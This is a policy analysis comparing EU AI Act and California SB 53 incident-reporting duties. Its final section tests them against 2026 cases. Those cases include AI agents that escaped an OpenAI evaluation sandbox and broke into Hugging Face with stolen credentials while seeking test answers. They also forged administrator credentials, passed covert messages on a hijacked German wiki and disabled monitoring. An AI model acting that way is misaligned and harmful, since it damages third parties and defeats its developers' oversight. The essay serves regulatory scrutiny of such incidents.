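# Whether serious-incident reporting laws should target catastrophic AI risk

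## What the European and Californian laws require companies to report

AI incident reporting laws require companies that build AI to tell a public authority when something goes badly wrong. The European Union included two such duties in its 2024 AI Act, and California included a third in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The European duties are based on harm to people, and a single death is enough to trigger them. California requires developers of the largest models to report four kinds of event, two of which are defined by "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk of more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Anyone who drafts the next such law has to decide whether to focus on catastrophe or also cover ordinary serious harm.

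Governments want these reports because they often have no other way to learn of a failure. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection, accountability, quick action and public trust as the aims. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds that the state must be able to respond if advanced models develop capabilities that threaten the public.

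### High-risk systems under Article 73

Both European duties turn on one term. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of four harms, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out:

- somebody's death, or serious damage to somebody's health;
- a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
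- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Nothing in the list depends on the number of victims. The words "directly or indirectly" widen the definition further. For example, "indirectly" covers a hiring tool that only ranks applicants, if a manager relies on the ranking to turn someone away. But the harm must have happened, so the definition excludes near misses, such as a system nearly killing somebody. DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has complained about the confusion.

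*Article 73* of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system (the company that develops it, or sells it under its own name) to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. High-risk systems are those the Act regulates strictly because of their use. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates borrowers, and safety components in transport and robot-assisted surgery.

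The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. If someone dies, the limit is 10 days, and a suspected causal link is enough to start the duty. The limit is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.

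A provider that does not yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could compromise a later inquiry. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately.

For AI in medical devices, Article 73 requires companies to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because manufacturers already report deaths and injuries under the rules for devices. The same limit applies to providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, if other EU law already requires equivalent reporting from them.

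### The most capable general-purpose models

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, and the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on the article expressly excludes large language models such as those behind ChatGPT. A separate provision, Article 55(1)(c), covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The makers of these models must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents. They report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

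One event can trigger both reporting duties. If a company builds a CV-sorting tool on another company's model and the tool discriminates against women, the tool's provider would have to report it under Article 73, and the model's maker might have to report it under Article 55.

"Without undue delay" is not a number of days. The Code of Practice, a voluntary code that turns the Act's duties for general-purpose models into detailed commitments, supplies the numbers. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary, a company that follows the Code must send its first report within

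- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

After that, the company sends an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

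The five-day limit does not fit the Act well, because a cybersecurity breach is not one of the four harms in Article 3(49). Either the Code goes further than the Act, or it assumes that a bad enough breach will always damage property or infrastructure. The definition also covers incidents of an AI *system*, while Article 55 deals with *models*, so it is unclear whether the reporting duty applies to a model that its developer is still testing in-house.

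Companies do not have to sign the Code. According to act legal, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, accept it as an adequate way to show compliance. A developer that does not sign has only the phrase "without undue delay" as guidance on when to report.

### California's four events

SB 53 applies to frontier developers: companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A frontier developer must report every "critical safety incident" involving its frontier models to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The California Legislature lists four:

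1. Somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or carries them off, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and harm results.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

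Catastrophic risk is defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that people could readily find elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

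California's law also covers incidents that fall short of catastrophe. Theft of weights and loss of control each become reportable if they cause one death or one injury. The injury need not be serious, so the bar is lower than the European "serious harm to a person's health". The figure of 50 matters only for the other two events. One of these, deception of the developer, is reportable even if it harms no one. This is a warning-sign trigger, a rule that makes an event reportable because it shows danger before anyone has been hurt. Article 3(49) has no such trigger.

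SB 53 is narrow because it requires reports only for incidents with certain causes, such as theft of a model's weights or loss of control of the model. If a chatbot's medical advice kills one patient, the death has none of these causes, so the developer does not have to report it to California. The same death could well be a serious incident under EU law. SB 53 also does not cover a discriminatory hiring tool, however many applicants it rejects.

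The statute's whistleblower protections use a second, wider definition of a critical safety incident, under which a theft of weights counts even if it leads only to property damage. This definition helps determine which employees are protected but does not widen the duty to report.

California's SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report, whatever their revenue. Some law-firm summaries limit the duty to "large" frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, but the signed bill contains no such limit. Neither does the codified section on Counsel Stack, a legal database, which reads "a frontier developer shall report". The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report faces no fine under SB 53.

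The developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police. Cal OES may also designate an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule, which developers may then choose to follow instead.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definitions of "critical safety incident" or "catastrophic risk". New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use California's definition, so they have the same gaps.

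### What applies in December 2026

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. The European duty for general-purpose models dates from August 2025, and the European Commission described the obligations for such models as already applicable while most of the high-risk rules had yet to apply. Herbosch (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told the AI Office about a July 2026 incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more information about recent incidents.

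Article 73 began to apply on 2 August 2026, although the main rules for high-risk systems, due the same month, were postponed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The postponement applies only to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a later chapter, so it kept its original date, when the Act's remaining provisions began to apply, according to a timeline by the law firm Abreu Advogados.

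Article 73 is in force but seems to apply to almost nothing yet. It binds providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in the postponed sections. Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system that reaches the market before Chapter III applies comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If this inference from how the provisions fit together is right, hardly any company will owe an Article 73 report before December 2027.

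Even then, the duty will start with gaps. A CV-sorting system that goes on sale in November 2027 can stay exempt indefinitely if its design doesn't change. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that later units of the same type and model can also stay exempt. Providers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Article 73 will no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's separate machinery regulation, to apply by August 2028.

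The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. Under the new Article 75(1a), providers of high-risk systems that the AI Office alone supervises will report to that office, which passes the information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. The AI Office alone supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include critical infrastructure, law enforcement and AI in regulated products. A developer that sells a hiring tool based on its own model will therefore send reports about both the tool and the model to one office. Article 73's deadlines still apply. The new article covers only high-risk systems, so the Article 55 duty is unchanged.

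Companies preparing for Article 73 still lack final guidance. The Act required the Commission to issue it by August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. At the end of May 2026, the Commission's page still had only the draft, and the Commission appears not to have published a final version since.

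| | AI Act, Article 73 | AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | All frontier developers |
| What | Serious incidents (four harms) | Serious incidents (four harms) | Critical safety incidents (four events) |
| To whom | National authorities; the AI Office for systems it alone supervises | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Cal OES; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police |
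| How fast | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | National law decides; €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover where the AI Office supervises | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
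| Status | In force since August 2026, with little to apply to before December 2027 | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 |

The maximum European penalty is the higher of the two amounts, so it grows with the company, while California's is fixed at $1 million. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest laboratories.

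## Choosing which harms count

A reporting law can target catastrophe by narrowing who must report, how large the harm must be, or what kind of event must have caused it. The EU's duty for general-purpose models narrows only who must report. It applies only to the makers of the most capable models, but they must report the same harms as the provider of a CV-sorting tool. SB 53 narrows all three through its compute threshold, its figures for catastrophic risk and its list of four events.

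Each filter has a weakness. A compute threshold is easy to check in advance but misses small models that turn out to be dangerous. A casualty threshold excludes harms that affect people one at a time. A list of events covers only the kinds of failure its drafters anticipated.

### Three ordinary cases under both laws

*Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), from the European Commission, gives the example of a recruitment system that discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, so that the employer never sees them. The system's provider would have to report this under Article 73, once that article has high-risk systems to apply to, whereas nobody has to report it to California. But the Commission reads the clause on fundamental rights narrowly, and counts only infringements that interfere significantly with rights "on a large scale", a condition that is not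 in the Act. It argues that authorities would otherwise receive a flow of reports that call for no action. If the final guidance keeps this reading, even the European law will have a size threshold for infringements of rights. A provider would probably not have to report a system that rejected one woman for being a woman, but would have to report one that rejected a few thousand.

In the Commission's medical example, an AI system analyses an image wrongly, and a physician who relies on the analysis makes a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient. This illustrates "indirect" causation well, but it is a poor example of an incident a company must report under Article 73. Software that reads scans for diagnosis is normally a medical device, so the manufacturer would report the injury under the device rules instead. The draft has only a bracketed ellipsis where its example for medical devices should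 be. If the physician had uploaded the scan to a general-purpose chatbot, the device rules might not apply, and the model's maker might owe the AI Office a report under Article 55.

SB 53 doesn't cover the misread scan either. Even if the same fault killed sixty patients, enough to exceed the law's casualty threshold, it still wouldn't be the kind of event the law covers.

The hardest case is a suicide after long chatbot use. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Article 73 would probably not apply to a similar death in Europe, because a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. Instead, the model's maker would have to report the death under Article 55 if the chatbot "directly or indirectly" led to it.

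A company could dispute that by questioning whether the chatbot caused the harm or whether there was an incident at all. For high-risk systems, the Commission's draft treats an incident as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. Suicide usually has several causes, and a developer might honestly not know whether the death would have happened anyway. The Act also requires an "incident or malfunctioning", and the Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. A chatbot that went along with a user's despair may have performed much as its developer trained it to. The draft does not govern general-purpose models, so the AI Office could take a different view on both points. If the chatbot ran on a model too small to count as having systemic risk, probably nobody would have to file a report.

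In California, the developer would not have to file a report under SB 53. A separate state law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services, but it does not require them to report a death.

### The case for aiming at catastrophe

Supporters of a narrow law begin by arguing that AI developers have information about their models that governments lack. After vetoing an earlier bill, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which reported in June 2025. *SB 53*, a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the group's finding that "frontier AI labs possess the most holistic information" about their models. The group compared the labs' position with that of the tobacco industry, which knew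 that smoking causes cancer and hid it.

The argument is stronger for harms that outsiders are less likely to discover. A patient or doctor can complain about a wrong diagnosis, but if a model deceives its developer's monitoring inside a data centre, perhaps nobody outside the company will ever find out. Companies have not filled this gap voluntarily. A Stanford team that includes Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the working group's report, studied 13 AI companies and found only three that regularly report incidents, according to CalMatters, a Californian news site.

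The burden also falls on few firms. Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, argued that the bill would cost smaller companies nothing and require little of large ones beyond what they already did voluntarily. Anthropic supported the bill, writing to the committee that without a legal duty, competition could push laboratories to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the bill, since it said it already followed the practices the bill would impose on its rivals.

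The committee listed neither OpenAI nor Meta as a supporter or an opponent. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it followed the EU's Code of Practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. Meta had refused to sign that Code a month earlier, saying it went beyond the AI Act. Both companies were arguing about how many sets of rules they should face, so their positions don't settle which harms belong in a report.

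Defenders of a narrow law can add that other laws already deal with ordinary harm. The EU partly accepts this argument, so where fields such as cybersecurity and finance have equivalent reporting rules, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of rights. The argument is stronger for some harms than for others. Device makers must already report injuries, so a second report about the misread scan would add little. But discrimination law, while it lets a rejected applicant sue, does not generally oblige the maker of the tool to tell anyone about the discrimination, and an applicant who never learns why she was rejected can make little use of that right.

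### The case for breadth, and the complaint that Europe goes too far

The main argument for covering a broad range of harms is that AI is already hurting people. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists a $25.6 million financial scam, help planning attacks with explosives, explicit deepfakes, election disinformation and the accidental deletion of all a company's code. Only the scam has a dollar figure, and SB 53's property-damage threshold is about forty times higher. CalMatters reported in December 2025 that unnamed critics fault the law for leaving out disinformation, sexism and racism, environmental damage, and government systems that score people and can cause them to lose benefits.

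The European law covers more of that list, but not all of it. It classifies many systems that decide on public benefits as high-risk. Disinformation can fall outside the law's definition of a serious incident, because a false story about an election can spread without causing any of the four harms in Article 3(49).

Rights advocates in Europe have therefore concentrated on keeping the broad range of harms already covered. In *EU opens consultation on AI incident reporting rules*, CADE, a project that supports civil society in digital policy, urged groups to take part in the 2025 consultation so that the reporting duties would address human rights as well as the concerns of companies and regulators. Industry pushed for narrower coverage. BSA (2025), an association of software companies, asked the Commission for "proportionality" in what qualifies as a serious incident and for alignment with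 existing EU rules.

The word "indirectly" is clearly open to that complaint. Latham & Watkins read the Commission's draft as making an indirect causal link sufficient, and a provider can fairly object that it does not control what a doctor or a recruiter does with its output. The draft partly answers this objection by limiting causation to cases in which people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and by excluding harm that comes from users' own unexpected errors. More basically, many high-risk systems only advise a person who then decides, so a law restricted to direct causation would exempt most of the harm they lead to. Narrowing the word "indirectly" therefore seems better than deleting it.

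In California, some of the bill's industry critics thought that even catastrophic risk was too loose a term. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the Assembly committee that the definition covered hypothetical scenarios, and that companies might face investigation over what a model might enable instead of what it had done. It preferred a threshold based on capabilities, deployment and use. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other business groups complained that the bill concentrated on large companies and so missed small developers of risky models. (The duty to report incidents has no revenue limit, so this objection applies mainly to the bill's other duties.)

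The two camps were closer than their arguments suggest. SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, but its registered supporters included organisations that work on present harms, such as the California Federation of Labor Unions, Oakland Privacy and Common Sense Media, as well as groups concerned with existential risk.

### How the Californian text narrowed

SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, to be able to shut the model down, and to hire outside auditors. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He objected that it did not consider whether a model was used in high-risk environments, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, criteria close to those the EU uses to identify high-risk systems. He also warned that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as large ones. SB 53 addresses neither objection, because it keeps the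 compute threshold and applies regardless of where people use the model. The biggest change was in developers' duties, which shifted in emphasis from prevention to disclosure.

Changes to SB 53 during the summer of 2025 narrowed the law overall. The casualty figure fell by half, which on its own would widen the law, but the changes to the list of events narrowed it by more. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, sets out the earlier text and the amendments agreed at the hearing.

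| | Text of 8 July | With the July committee amendments | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties in "catastrophic risk" | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Unauthorized access to weights, or their theft | Always reportable | Always reportable | Only if death or injury results |
| Loss of control | Death, injury or property damage | Death, injury or property damage | Death or injury |
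| Deception of the developer outside a test | Always reportable | Always reportable | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Model first reaches a danger threshold set by its developer | Not reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Recipient | Attorney General | Attorney General | Cal OES |

In its September analysis, the committee attributed the later narrowing to "opposition concerns". Two smaller edits also narrowed the definition. The July text covered mass harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but by September only a single incident counted. A model that defrauded thousands of people of a billion dollars over a year could have met the July definition but probably does not meet the present one. The July text also counted a model's capacity to "assist in a cyberattack", whereas the September text requires the model to act without meaningful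 human oversight. An attack in which a criminal gang closely directs the model throughout therefore falls outside that clause.

New York followed a similar path. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set its harm threshold at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also made some events reportable, including theft of a model's weights, if they gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. Developers would have had 72 hours to report. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it largely in California's language. The rewritten act has a lower casualty figure and requires developers to report a theft of weights only if somebody is hurt.

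### Whether small incidents teach about large ones

Some advocates of breadth also claim that a regulator collecting reports of many small incidents will learn how to prevent the rare large one. The idea comes from industrial safety. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated in 1931 that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. If all of these had the same causes, removing the causes of the small accidents would prevent the large ones too.

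Minor accidents and catastrophes often have different causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had taken its improving rate of personal injuries as a sign that its processes were safe. BP could learn little about the risk of an explosion from how often workers slipped or fell.

With AI too, a small incident is evidence about a catastrophe if the two share a mechanism. A thousand reports of biased hiring tools would show very little about whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen. The deleted company code on Wei and Heim's list is more informative, because an AI system took a destructive action that nobody wanted, and a more capable system with wider access could do the same on a larger scale. This is a reason for a law aimed at catastrophe to require reports of smaller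 harms while still limiting the kinds of event it covers. It does not justify adding every ordinary harm. The reason to report those is that the people who suffer them matter, whether or not their cases predict anything.

Existing collections of incidents can't show how often small failures precede large ones. The best known, the AI Incident Database, takes submissions from the public, and the OECD's monitor searches the web for media reports, so both are likely to over-represent harms that somebody outside the company noticed and thought worth publicising. They can show that a type of failure has happened but not its rate, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how often people used the systems without trouble. Wei and Heim add that such databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident and have little support from industry. Most of the top contributors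 to the AI Incident Database come from civil society.

### Running two systems side by side

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines. They distinguish safety learning (using past incidents to prevent new ones) from accountability (making somebody answer for the harm). Few systems achieve both, because the two goals require opposite designs. An engineer will describe a mistake candidly to an office that cannot punish anyone, but the company's lawyers will write the report if the office can issue fines. The Commission nonetheless wants the single duty in Article 73 to serve both goals.

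Wei and Heim suggest that a government with several goals may need several systems, such as a confidential channel for industry to share lessons and a separate one for citizens to report harm and trigger audits. The Californian working group proposed a milder version that combines mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. SB 53 follows this structure by letting members of the public, as well as developers, report to Cal OES. But it limits those reports to critical safety incidents, which excludes harms such as an AI system unfairly rejecting a job applicant.

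Aviation offers some evidence that several reporting channels can work together. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the agency's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Its air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added detail to another 7% that had already arrived from elsewhere, so duplicate reports were useful. But a bird strike is easy to recognise, and the agency has decades of expertise. A chatbot's part in a suicide is harder to identify, and an emergency-services office that began receiving AI reports in January 2026 lacks comparable expertise.

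Separate systems also have drawbacks, since companies may report one event twice and agencies must pass information to one another. The EU already has some of these problems without the full benefit, because reports under its two duties go to different offices, but both duties use the same definition of harm and carry fines. Even so, two systems seem better than one list meant to serve every purpose. Frontier developers could be required to report dangerous kinds of event even when the harm is small, while a second channel, open to users and employers, collected reports of discrimination, injuries and deaths from AI systems of any size. In California the second channel would need its own definition of harm, because lowering SB 53's threshold from 50 casualties to one would still leave out the hiring tool, the misread scan and the suicide.

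## Testing the laws on the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. They had evaded their developer's control and attacked another company without human direction, both of which SB 53 names in its definition of catastrophic risk. But they injured nobody, so it was unclear whether anyone had a legal duty to report the event.

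### How the break-in became public

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, in which an agent (a model that acts through software tools with little human direction) must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. To find out what the models could do, the company ran them with weaker safeguards than its released products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that it never meant to release accounted for most of the activity.

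The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on these began to look for answers elsewhere. They got onto the internet, shared discoveries on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and used exposed credentials and unknown software flaws to enter Hugging Face's servers. The intrusion did not affect their scores. Most already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

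Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California later said the intrusion involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents on an internal OpenAI service |
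| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the service fails, then rebuilds it |
| 10–13 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an autonomous AI agent |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the attack |
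| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and discloses its involvement publicly |
| Late July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed report, and OpenAI adds a short update |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, publish an independent one |

Reporting deadlines usually run from the day a company becomes aware of an incident, so the deadline here depends on whose awareness counts. One OpenAI team saw the message board in late May. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant it was, and they let the evaluations resume.

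### The break-in under SB 53

California's law defines frontier models by training compute, so it covers unreleased models too. OpenAI describes the unreleased research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, so the law probably covered it. The incident was not reportable because it was not among the events the law lists.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the break-in with each of the four kinds of critical safety incident. It didn't qualify as three of them because it didn't cause the required harm. Nobody was injured, and on their reading a catastrophic risk "materializes" only with mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The break-in otherwise fits the loss-of-control category rather well, and one minor injury would have made it reportable. It might also have been reportable under the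 July 2025 draft of the bill, which counted property damage from a loss of control, though OpenAI could have disputed whether a compromised server is damaged property.

That leaves the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. To qualify, the incident must meet three conditions.

**Deception of the developer.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which could count as deception. Arnold and Llerena point out that deception is hard to define, especially if it depends on an agent's intent, and that outsiders could not tell in July whether the agents had tried to hide anything. OpenAI's August account strengthens the case somewhat, because agents forged administrator credentials for one of the company's internal services, which is deceptive in the ordinary sense. But much of the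 rest of the account describes agents trying every route they could find, which does not by itself show that they were hiding anything.

**The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it.** The break-in began during a test meant to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met, because as far as they know nobody designed the evaluation to provoke an attack on a real company. OpenAI could answer that anyone who tests offensive hacking with reduced safeguards invites this kind of incident. That answer seems weak, because the exemption is for tests designed to elicit the deception itself.

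**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy. Better autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability, and an intrusion with little financial damage falls far short of 50 casualties. But one could reasonably argue that the condition was met, because the agents did two of the things the statute lists under catastrophic risk, and only the scale was missing. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in August, which would be hard to reconcile with a claim that it showed no increase in risk. The clause gives no baseline for measuring an increase, so either side could be right.

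The state decided that the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in September in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The state's reasoning would also excuse OpenAI in New York and Illinois. State Senator Scott Wiener, the author of both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, said Newsom should have kept to the original bill.

Arnold and Llerena also object that a developer must establish whether its model was deceptive, and whether the event shows greater risk, before it knows if it has to report. Governments want reports largely to find out those things. In practice the developer makes the judgement alone, when nobody else has the facts to challenge it.

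A later disclosure fits the fourth kind of event better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). This is close to the statute's wording on subverting a developer's monitoring. But OpenAI would have to report the episode to California only if the agents had used deception and the episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

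### The break-in under the AI Act

OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in. Herbosch and co-author Hannes Bastians argue that the AI Act made the break-in reportable but may not require reports of similar incidents in future. A future case could fall outside the duty because of either the harm or the model involved.

The break-in fits the harms listed in Article 3(49) only loosely. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure. Of the four kinds of harm, serious harm to property is the most likely to apply, though a breach of data-protection law could also count if the private datasets held personal information. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, applies more clearly because it sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. If the five days ran from 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, its first report was due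 on 25 July.

The question about the model is harder because Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and the developer never put the model mainly responsible on the market. The law can be read in two ways here.

Under the narrow reading of the Act, companies don't have to report serious incidents involving models they use only internally. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary by Zhang Ying, bases this reading on three definitions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is a company that places a model on the market, and placing it on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. The duties for general-purpose models, including serious-incident reporting, therefore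 seem to apply only after a model is released. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, likewise describes the Act as product legislation, though he thinks there is no consensus on how it treats models still in testing.

Andrš (2026) argues for the wide reading in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*: a developer can owe duties for a model it never sells. The European Commission leans this way. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. Recital 97, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, gives some support. Under it, general-purpose models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but its next sentence repeats the exclusion for research before release.

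The exemption in Article 2 also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which stays within the Act. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported that it is unclear how this exception applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. This definition describes a planned trial and fits an escape poorly, though one could argue that the test became a real-world test once the agents reached Hugging Face.

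The narrow reading follows the text more closely, at least for a model that never goes on sale. The wide reading better fits the purpose of the rules, because developers run their strongest models internally first, often with fewer safeguards. Only the EU's courts or legislators can settle which applies. OpenAI could not rely fully on the exemption in the July case, because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Its agents repeated one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. If the unreleased model had acted alone, the argument for a duty to report would have been weaker, even though the damage to Hugging Face would have been about the same.

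OpenAI's conduct was uneven. In May, its models had escaped another test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew of this incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but said the company had filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law does not make entirely clear how severe an incident must be to require a report.

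### The German wiki

For about two months in the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, writing roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, calling it misalignment (a model pursuing something its developer did not intend). According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Reuters established that the company's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before the company said anything.

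The wiki is an easier case than Hugging Face under California's law. Nobody was injured, and a message board on an abandoned website does not by itself show a greater risk of mass death. The European definition hardly fits either. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applies. The question about unreleased models also arises here, and neither OpenAI nor the Commission has publicly addressed it.

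OpenAI filed a report with the Commission anyway. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed receiving it but would not say when OpenAI sent it. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether the company met the standard of "without undue delay". Neither side has explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy. Regnier said such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company intends to take.

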